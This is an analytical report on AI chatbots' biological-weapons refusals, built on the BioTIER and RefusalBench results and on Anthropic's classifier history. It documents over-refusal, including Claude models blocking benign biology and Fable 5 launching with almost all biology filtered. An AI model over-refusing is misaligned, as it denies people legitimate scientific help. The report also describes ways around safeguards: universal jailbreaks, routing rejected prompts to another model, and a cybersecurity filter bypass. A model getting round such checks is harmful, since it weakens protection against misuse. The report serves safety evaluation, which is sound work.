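# Whether and why leading AI chatbots kept refusing to help with biological weapons

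## How chatbots refuse biological-weapons requests, and what would count as loosening

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. Their developers try to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or toxin used against people, animals or crops. They train the models to decline such requests and use separate software to block requests and answers. A refusal here means any case where the model or the system around it withholds the substance of what the user wanted.

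One might expect commercial pressure to weaken these blocks, because refusals annoy customers, who can easily switch to a rival's product. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) observe in *RefusalBench* that leading developers now compete openly on how seldom their models refuse harmless requests. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's filters. On this view, the pressure to be useful eventually weakens every restriction on AI, so the restriction on biological weapons should have weakened too. If it held, the possible explanations are legal exposure, agreement among experts, fear for the company's reputation, and the small number of legitimate users whom the blocks affect.

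In this report, loosening means that a later model or update gives general users help that the developer's earlier safeguards were meant to block. Unblocking harmless questions, such as those about cholesterol, doesn't count, because it corrects a mistake.

### Three kinds of request

An explicit weapons request is one whose content makes a harmful purpose plain, with no research or medical framing. For example, a user says they want to start an epidemic and asks for help. A developer loses almost nothing by refusing these requests, because hardly any legitimate customers make them. In contrast, people ask ordinary biology questions for harmless reasons, such as to learn what a blood test result means or why antibiotics don't work on a cold. Refusing these questions is called over-refusal, or a false positive.

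The hard cases are dual-use requests, which serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Some of the help a chatbot could give with either kind of work would also be useful to a poisoner.

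Weidener and colleagues designed their test around this difficulty. They wrote 47 sets of three research requests, and the requests in each set pose the same protein-design task with different targets. In one set the task is to design a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a toxin that the US government regulates. Only the target changes, so a difference in refusals reflects the target and not the phrasing. Even the riskiest version has an obvious good use, since a molecule that binds to a toxin might become an antidote.

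Another way to sort requests is by how dangerous the information would be, whatever the user's stated purpose. In *BioTIER*, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) use three tiers: a narrow set of topics that no general user should get help with, a wider set of dual-use research that they would open to verified scientists, and related biology that a chatbot should always answer questions about. Even a calm, academic question can therefore fall in the most restricted tier. The headline refusal rate combines the two more restricted tiers, so it could fall a long way even if chatbots still refused every explicit weapons request.

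### One request, layer by layer

The first safeguard comes before training, when developers can use keyword filters or automated classifiers to remove hazardous material from the text a model will learn from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists this in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) as a practice of some member companies but not all. Vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same literature, so filtering can make a model less useful to a graduate student who wants detailed help growing a virus for a live vaccine. A capable model may also work out the missing information from harmless material.

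The next step is refusal training. Developers train the model on examples of good behaviour, including polite refusals, and then reward it for answers that human raters, or another AI system applying written principles, rate more highly. Every member of the Forum names this technique in its safety framework. Because it changes the model's behaviour without removing the underlying information, further training can undo it. The developer controls that further training for a closed model, which users can reach only through the servers of the developer or a licensed partner, but nobody controls it for an open-weight model.

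Data filtering and refusal training are model-level safeguards, which are built into the model itself. The remaining layers are system-level, imposed by the company's software around the model. The most important is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and blocks whatever falls in a forbidden category. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on examples derived from written rules about what to allow and what to block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for users, the checks on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the student's question. Text that the student never typed can therefore trigger a block.

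When Anthropic's safeguards block a request, a fallback can send it to a less capable model. The student's question about the virus would go from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, and the student would see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The fallback complicates any count of refusals because it is on by default in Anthropic's apps but off for programmers who connect to the model directly, until they configure it. Marshall and colleagues test models through such direct connections and record a refusal whenever the system returns a refusal signal. They could therefore record a refusal for a question that a weaker model would have answered for someone using the app.

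The last layer of safeguards applies to the user's account. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that block a suspicious response and trigger an automated review. Human reviewers are brought in if necessary, and the account can be suspended. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company removes users who persistently try to break its safeguards. Reviewers can look at months of activity, while a classifier mostly works from one conversation.

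In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts in five cases of biological research, though it did not allege that the researchers meant harm. Fox Business describes one of the cases in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Claude had blocked a request for help with a grant proposal on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, but the researchers were using an outside service that automatically passed rejected prompts to another AI model. This gives the commercial argument some support, because a company that refuses a request can lose the user to a competitor almost immediately.

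### Where loosening would show

The simplest measure is how often each new model refuses a fixed set of prompts. Marshall and colleagues use 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer, and they send each one to the model ten times. Three smaller AI models then vote on whether each reply contains the substance of what the prompt asked for. A partial answer counts as an answer, and so does a full answer with a stern warning.

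This makes comparisons clean, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that yes-or-no scoring can't register a move from full help to grudging, partial help, or back. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they compared hedged and then helped with dual-use requests, which a plain refusal rate doesn't show. The second is that a chatbot's behavior can change while its name stays the same. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, one up and two down. The one that rose was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the share of its refusals that came from Google's surrounding system, rather than the model's own reply, went from none to nearly all. Google had evidently changed the filter, so a comparison of model generations that ignored the test date would have wrongly attributed the change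 to the model.

Loosening could also show up in the range of topics that a classifier covers. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then narrowed the block in August 2026, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. By the definition above, this was mostly not loosening, because the requests it released were largely health and classroom questions. These had been blocked as part of what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning material that is very likely harmless but close to harmful material. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. However, the evidence that the new classifier still blocks harmful requests comes from Anthropic itself, and its wording allows for exceptions. It reported that the classifier would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, and its help page describes blocking "a large fraction"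 of dual-use queries.

Sending a chatbot each prompt once does not measure its resistance to determined misuse, because people can keep trying, and a system that does well on the first attempt can do poorly on the twentieth. A monitor that OpenAI introduced for its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. But CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the figure did not account for users who reword and retry, a gap it left to human oversight. Some companies also try to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier stops before any answer begins, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks.

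A company can also exempt some users through vetted access, applying lighter safeguards to users or institutions whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for participants in trusted-access programmes. Such exemptions don't change the safeguards for general users, so they are not loosening in themselves, but they would be if the vetting became a formality. Access was narrow at one stage in 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company kept biology and chemistry researchers on its weaker Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme for Mythos-class models.

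These measures can easily move in opposite directions. In a single month, a company might shorten its list of blocked topics, strengthen the classifier on the topics that remain, and give verified virologists separate access. Its refusal rate on a broad set of biology questions would fall, but so would the help available to a would-be attacker. Conversely, a company that blocks every question containing the word "virus" will have a high refusal rate but may still help someone who keeps trying. Refusing more dangerous requests also doesn't have to mean answering fewer benign ones. On the same prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more of the dangerous requests after Google's change and answered nearly the same number of benign ones.

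### The same refusal rate on a stronger model

A model's refusal rate can stay the same while the danger grows. The danger is roughly the share of dangerous requests that get through multiplied by uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other sources give. Suppose a model and its successor each refuse 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, but the successor's answers are three times as useful to an attacker. The five answers that get through are then three times as dangerous, and the successor would have to refuse more than 98% of requests to keep the danger from rising.

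The multiplier is hard to measure, but it has grown in planning exercises done on paper. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with an unrestricted version of Claude as well. Those with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. A similar 2023 experiment with earlier models found no significant difference. The laboratory evidence is weaker. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and showed no uplift, and Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial with mid-2025 models in which novices gained no significant overall benefit, though there were signs that the models helped with individual steps.

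Companies have tied their safeguards to what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which company policy requires stronger protection before release. In September 2025 Anthropic ran its real-time biology classifiers only on the Claude Opus 4 family, because those were the only models for which it could not rule out meaningful uplift. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the company's 2025 models as well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It described their safeguards as correspondingly less strict and aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Fable 5, by contrast, can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks.

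A rising refusal rate is weak evidence that a company has become more cautious, because the company may be applying the same standard to a more dangerous model. A flat rate on a much stronger model would not meet the definition of loosening, but it would still leave the public less protected.

### The starting point in 2023

In the months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to outside specialists, including experts in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and asked them to look for the worst uses they could find. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed one of these testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kahn, who studied the risk of unintended conflict, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly in a version without its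 safety features, and said, "I didn't think it was that scary."

In its published account of the tests, OpenAI identified speed and convenience as the main danger. GPT-4 could gather information that was public but hard to find, and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. The company reported that technical measures and policy enforcement had reduced harmful answers in the released version, but that many risks remained. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, whom Gaulkin also interviewed, was more concerned that other developers would release models without the same safeguards.

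In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test major new models before release, including for biological risks, and to publish what they learned about each model's abilities and limits. The commitments carried no penalties, and because they required no particular level of refusal, a developer could have kept all of them and still loosened its filters.

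## Refusal tests across model generations

The 2023 commitments left each company to decide how much its models should refuse. The best record of what the companies did dates from 2026, when two research groups each tested many models on a fixed set of biology prompts. SecureBio's BioTIER covers 52 models from ten developers, going back to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. RefusalBench, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, covers 19 models. On BioTIER, newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refuse far more of the dangerous prompts than their predecessors do. But two leading models became noticeably more permissive within a few weeks in mid-2026, though their names stayed the same.

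### BioTIER's prompts and scoring

Fifteen specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields wrote the 542 prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the reviewers agreed. The headline refusal rate covers 398 of the prompts, all 249 in the most restricted tier and all 149 in the dual-use tier.

The other 144 prompts are benign, and a model should answer them. Ten of their 24 themes, including the history of weapons programmes and the rules for laboratory safety, are closely related to dangerous material. A model that reacts to alarming words will wrongly refuse prompts on these themes. To catch models that wrongly answer dangerous prompts, the researchers varied the tone, length and assumed expertise of those prompts, some of which never name a pathogen.

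The researchers ran each model at its highest public reasoning setting, or with a generous allowance for reasoning, and sent each prompt with no earlier conversation and no tools. Three small models, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, voted on the replies and agreed about 96% of the time. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and scored it by the share of runs in which the model refused, so seven refusals counted as 0.7. A model's refusal rate is the average of its scores across all prompts.

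### Newer models refuse more

The table gives the share of the 398 dangerous prompts that each group of models refused when Marshall and colleagues first tested them, between April and June 2026.

| Model line | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-4 series: 11–26% | GPT-5 series: 47–73% |
| Google's Gemini | Gemini 2.5: 9–12% | Gemini 3 to 3.5: 45–54% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4: 28% | Sonnet 4.6: 96% |
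| Anthropic's Claude Opus | Opus 4: just over 90% | Opus 4.8: 95% |

If competition had been wearing the safeguards down, the right-hand column would have the lower numbers. In every row it has the higher ones.

The rise in refusals followed the models' capabilities more closely than their release dates. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 are from the same generation, but Sonnet 4 refused 28% of the dangerous prompts and Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to the stricter protections that Anthropic reserved for its most capable models from May 2025. Sonnet caught up in version 4.5, but the small Claude Haiku 4.5 still refused only 41%. OpenAI's models show a similar split. The o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, came out in December 2024 and refused about two-thirds of the prompts. GPT-4.1 came out four months later without that kind of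 reasoning and, like the rest of the GPT-4 series, refused about a quarter at most.

OpenAI's refusal rate then levelled off, at 73.1% for o3, 73.4% for GPT-5 and 73.3% for GPT-5.4, before falling to 67.2% for GPT-5.5. The models became much more capable over the same period, so even a level rate probably left the public less protected than before. The rate for Google's small models also fell slightly, from 54% of the dangerous prompts for Gemini 3 Flash to less than half for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest.

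No open-weight model refused half of the dangerous prompts. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate among them, at 47%. Three models from the French company Mistral refused 9 to 10%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from China, refused 5.6%, the lowest rate of all 52 models.

Only ten of the 398 prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven runs out of ten. Most models answered all 12 prompts on one high-risk topic, whose name the researchers withheld. Even the four strictest models, all Claude models, answered between six and ten of those 12. Anthropic's models therefore often failed to refuse on this topic despite their high overall refusal rate, as did nearly every other developer's models.

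### The cost in harmless questions

Most of the 52 models, including every GPT-5 model except the smallest, GPT-5 nano, answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. OpenAI's full-size models had gone from refusing at most a quarter of the dangerous prompts to refusing around 70%, while still answering almost all the benign ones. A company has little commercial reason to remove a block that affects so few benign requests.

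Claude models refused benign prompts more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more dangerous prompts than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the benign ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The other heavily protected Claude models answered 86 to 89%. Of the 33 benign prompts that Sonnet 4.6 usually refused, 23 came from the themes that border on dangerous material. Marshall and colleagues also found that Claude models more often refuse conceptual questions, whereas other companies' models mostly refuse practical ones.

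These figures understate how much refusals hinder scientists. BioTIER scores a refusal of a dual-use question as correct even when a virologist has a good reason to ask, because the test is designed around a general user whom nobody has vetted. A company's chatbot could score perfectly on both halves of BioTIER and still be useless to a vaccine laboratory without vetted access.

### Four models tested twice

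On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5% after Google changed its filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. On the benign prompts, none of the four changed by more than about two percentage points.

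The two drops in refusal rates look worse when measured by the share of dangerous prompts answered. GPT-5.5 answered about 33% of them in May and 48% in July, so a general user could get roughly 45% more of them answered. Grok 4.20's share rose from 20% to 32%, an increase of about 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell by half.

These drops are the best evidence of loosening in either test. The prompts, grading and model names stayed the same, and the extra answers were spread across many topics, so the companies had not just unblocked one overprotected subject. But the scores can't show what the companies intended. OpenAI or xAI might have relaxed a filter on purpose, or replaced it with one that happened to miss more. The companies may also never have meant to block some of the dual-use prompts, and answering those more often would not count as loosening.

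It is also unclear whether the lower refusal rates lasted. OpenAI's next flagship refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, close to GPT-5.5's score in May, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. xAI's later Grok 4.6 did better on BioSecBench-Refusal than any other model that LatchBio, a biology-software company, had tried. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) introduced this test for AI agents in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*.

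An earlier experiment shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. It refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 did with filters on, but SecureBio concluded that the comparison showed nothing definite about the product OpenAI would later sell. Because a company can change a model's refusal rate quickly without retraining it, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues for frequent retesting and promises a regularly updated public tracker.

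### Requests that every model should refuse

Weidener and colleagues wanted to know which models a scientist could rely on for protein design, where a single refusal can stop a long automated job. In May 2026 they ran their 47 matched sets of prompts, 141 prompts in total, five times on each of 19 models. Every model got the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Other AI models, usually three, sorted the replies, and none judged a model from its own developer. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined outright or answered a different question.

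They also wrote 15 prompts as a check on the exercise. Each openly asks for usable steps to make something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. These prompts are the closest in either test to explicit weapons requests.

Each model received each of the 15 prompts five times, so it had 75 chances to refuse. The four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. Cheaper models refused far less often, even when they came from a leading company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 8 times and Amazon's Nova Pro 7. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each refused once. The software that counted these refusals searched for set phrases near the start of each reply, so it could miss a roundabout refusal. In a check on 150 replies to the main prompts, though,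 its results differed from those of the judging models only four times.

So the leading companies' flagship models reliably refuse explicit requests, at least when someone makes them plainly and only once, but not all of those companies' products do. GPT-5.5 refused all 15 prompts in the same month that it answered a third of BioTIER's dangerous ones. The flagship models differ from each other, and change from month to month, mostly in how they respond to requests with a less obvious purpose.

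RefusalBench can't show how long this has been true, because its panel has no GPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 model. For the same reason, it can't be used to check whether the rise BioTIER found between generations also occurred for explicit requests alone.

### Telling danger from biology

A model can reach a high refusal rate by singling out dangerous prompts or by refusing nearly everything. Weidener and colleagues distinguish the two with Youden's J, a statistic doctors use to judge diagnostic tests. Here it is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest of the 19 models. A model that refused everything would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refused nothing.

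| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

J gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, which few people worried about biological weapons would do. Grok 4.20 has the best score even though it let through 18% of the dual-use prompts, while Claude Opus 4.7 let through none and scored 0.23. J is useful for judging how precisely a company has targeted its safeguards, but it is a poor measure of how much danger gets past them. It also depends on the choice of prompts. Replacing the dual-use prompts with the 15 explicit requests raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.13 to 0.92,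 because the model refuses openly malicious requests and mostly helps with everything else.

The Claude models refused many of the benign prompts, even though these concern human proteins that drug developers commonly target. Across the four Claude models, 10% of requests to predict a harmless protein's structure were refused, compared with 84% of requests to design an enzyme. The judging models attributed 99.8% of all the Claude refusals to company safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign that the refusals were a few standard messages, possibly from a filter outside the model, rather than case-by-case judgments.

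Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between late 2025 and April 2026. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and answered none that 4.6 had usually refused. Of those 23 prompts, 21 were benign. The refusal rate on dual-use prompts was already 100%, so the additional refusals of benign prompts lowered J from 0.67 to 0.23.

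Anthropic then partly reversed this. In later results that Weidener and colleagues posted online, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts and still refused every dual-use one. Two of the three judging models had changed by then, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. On BioTIER, however, version 4.8 also answered a larger share of benign prompts than 4.7 did, and it refused dangerous prompts about as often. Anthropic was correcting over-refusal, which could be mistaken for loosening if only total refusals were counted.

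### Why Kimi K2.6 scores so differently on the two tests

Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts in RefusalBench, more than any other model, but it was among the permissive models on BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues' figures imply that it answered about 324 of the 398 dangerous prompts in at least four runs out of ten.

Neither group explains the gap, but their results narrow down the possible causes. Kimi refused 91.5% of the RefusalBench prompts about harmless human proteins, so unusual sensitivity to danger can't explain its refusals. Something common to all the prompts must have triggered them, most likely the kind of work involved, since every RefusalBench prompt is about computational protein design and many call for a complete plan. BioTIER covers a much wider range of subjects and ways of asking. Its benign set includes a few questions on protein engineering, and Kimi answered about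 98% or more of that set, so mentioning proteins is probably not enough to trigger a refusal.

The two groups may also have used different hosts for the model, which could matter because any company can host an open-weight model and add its own filters. Another possible cause is the opening instruction in RefusalBench. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other instructions on five models, the refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by less than 7 percentage points, but those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points, mostly when the instruction told the model to be cautious. Kimi was not among the five. Whatever the cause, relying on only one of the two tests would have given a badly misleading picture of this model.

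### What the scores leave out

Marshall and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 6 April 2026, three years after its release. OpenAI could have changed the filters around it many times by then, and nobody can now check how often it refused in 2023. The rise in refusals between generations is smaller than it looks if GPT-4 refused more in 2023 than it does now, and larger if OpenAI has since added filters to it.

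In the July re-run, one model's score moved by 28 percentage points in seven weeks, so a difference of five or ten points between two versions tested on different days means little. The dip from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in the first round falls in that range. The larger jumps are harder to dismiss. Even the most cautious Gemini 2.5 model scored about 33 points below the least cautious Gemini 3 model, and the original GPT-5 scored almost 50 points above the highest-scoring GPT-4 series model.

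Both tests also sent each prompt on its own, so neither measured how well the models resist a persistent user. Weidener and colleagues cite *HarmBench*, a 2024 study of determined misuse in general, in which every model failed against at least one of the attack methods tested.

Yes-or-no scoring also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench, but it gave full help with just 16%. In 64% of cases it gave partial help, with warnings or gaps. When SecureBio gave the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 longer tasks, the model sometimes responded with a refusal and then supplied part of the solution. Neither test grades whether the information in an answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm, so the rates measure only what a company's safeguards let through.

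Companies might also tune their models to a known test. Developers can obtain BioTIER to check models before release, and several AI firms helped fund its development, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in the design or analysis. The researchers withheld some prompts so they could detect a model trained on the rest. Two of the four models they have retested so far got worse, which is hard to reconcile with such training.

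Both sets of results also leave out the newest safeguards. The latest Claude model in either set is Opus 4.8, so neither covers Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a filter on nearly all of biology.

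## Anthropic: from the first biology classifiers to Claude Fable 5.2

Neither test covers Fable 5, so most of what outsiders know about its biology filter comes from Anthropic. The company built its first such filter as an experiment in early 2025. It narrowed the filter in August 2026, and this is the hardest step since then to judge, because Anthropic has published much more about the harmless questions the filter no longer blocks than about the dangerous ones it still catches.

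### The first classifiers and what they cost

People kept getting around refusal training with universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that unlock a whole range of forbidden subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a second line of defence. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English for what users could and could not get help with, and used a language model to turn it into a large set of example requests and answers. They then trained two classifiers on the examples, one to check what users typed and one to check what the model wrote back. If the rules needed changing, they could generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without altering the main model.

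The researchers estimate that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that made it answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. A later version was practical for everyday use. It refused about four more of every thousand requests from real users (an increase of 0.38 percentage points) and needed 23.7% more computing. The researchers measured this later version's robustness with automated tests rather than human testers.

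Four extra refusals in a thousand would bother few customers. The added computing cost was more serious, because a developer that pays nearly a quarter more to produce each answer has good reason to use the filter only where it seems necessary.

### Why Opus 4 got the filter and Sonnet 4 didn't

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These levels are defined in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to the harm the model could do.

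Anthropic switched on the protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having shown that the model could help someone build a weapon. It explained that September that its tests no longer let it confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training to do so. Within a year, Claude had gone from below leading experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Under a rule of this kind, doubt about whether a model is dangerous is enough to require safeguards.

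The new classifiers scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked what Anthropic described as a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were a major initial focus because an infectious disease can spread far beyond its first victims. ASL-3 also tightened security against theft of the model, since a thief could run it without the classifiers.

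In practice the block may not have been so narrow. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of BioTIER prompts in 2026, so it must have refused more than 100 of the 149 dual-use prompts, even if it refused every prompt in the most restricted tier. Anthropic might have widened the filter by then, or the model's own training might account for many of the refusals.

Smaller models did not have the classifiers, so if Opus 4 refused a question, the user could ask Sonnet 4 instead. Anthropic assumed that a weaker model's answer would add little to what the user could find elsewhere. It still monitored all its models for misuse, but such monitoring often catches people only after they have received an answer.

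### Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model in Mythos, its most capable class, to a limited group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. On 9 June it released another Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons questions was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

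Anthropic's example of that work was a test involving a simple virus that scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. A short list of forbidden topics can't cover a skill like this, because the same reasoning is useful for both medicines and weapons.

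Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model. It could have delayed Fable 5 until it had a more precise filter, but it estimated that this would take weeks or months. The hurry to release the model led to a stricter safeguard, although people usually expect commercial pressure to weaken safeguards. This happened because blocking a whole subject is faster than teaching a classifier to tell a vaccine question from a weapons question.

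The block was also unlikely to lose Anthropic many customers. In most cases, a blocked user still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which is less annoying than a refusal. Programmers and office workers had little reason to leave over a block on biology questions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic reported that the new model outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on every benchmark.

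The company's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers every topic that triggers a switch from Fable 5 to Opus, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it provides very little information about biology. If one session in fifty concerned biology and the filter interrupted all of them, they would add only two percentage points to the total, but a biology student would find the model useless for coursework.

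Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking stopped some sessions mid-task over harmless requests and became a running joke among users. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

### The shutdown in June

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

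The reason was cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because much weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new cybersecurity classifier, which stopped the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

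Anthropic announced no change to the biology filter when it brought Fable 5 back. In August it measured its improvements against the filter from launch, which suggests the original block had stayed in place.

Even so, the shutdown matters for biology because it showed that failing to block a request can hurt a developer much more than blocking a harmless one. Anthropic had drawn complaints and jokes for blocking textbook questions, but a single bypass that it thought minor took its best model off the market for nearly three weeks.

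### Was the August update loosening?

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and described the permitted uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company before retraining the classifier.

To explain the result, Anthropic sorted biology requests into four groups. It blocks clearly harmful and dual-use requests, and aims to allow clearly benign ones. The fourth group, the safety margin, falls between the dual-use and clearly benign requests, and at launch it included most ordinary biology. In August Anthropic moved the boundary for blocking back through the margin, but says it still blocks dual-use requests.

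Of every 100 biology requests that Fable 5 would have passed to an Opus model at launch, about 85 would stay with Fable 5 after the update. If Anthropic is right that it still blocks dual-use and harmful requests, those 85 were harmless, and at most about 15 of the 100 were requests the launch filter was meant to stop. Anthropic had said in June that it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible. On this reading, the update corrected over-refusal that Anthropic had knowingly accepted for a limited time.

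However, it is not entirely clear what the 85% figure measures, because Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August, Anthropic gave it as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, in the announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave it as the fall in blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Only the August description would include any dual-use requests that had started to get through.

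The headline of Constantin's article called the change loosening, but Constantin also described it as "a rewrite, not a removal". Outsiders can't easily settle which description fits better. They can send Fable 5 questions and count the fallbacks, but Anthropic only outlined the new rules, so they can't always tell which questions it meant to block. The August announcement also gave no rate of missed harmful requests, either before or after the update.

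Several independent organisations had already been unable to evaluate Fable 5's general abilities fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days. A biosecurity group with a secret set of dangerous prompts would also worry about Anthropic keeping them.

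The August update may also have made the biology filter easier to get around, even if the filter still catches every dual-use question that someone asks plainly. Anthropic says of its cybersecurity filter that many jailbreaks get only a little way past the boundary. The extra material they reach is still harmless if the safety margin is wide, but could be dual-use if it is narrow. The biology filter has the same kind of margin, which the August update narrowed. A more precise classifier would make up for some of this, but Anthropic published no measurement of how much.

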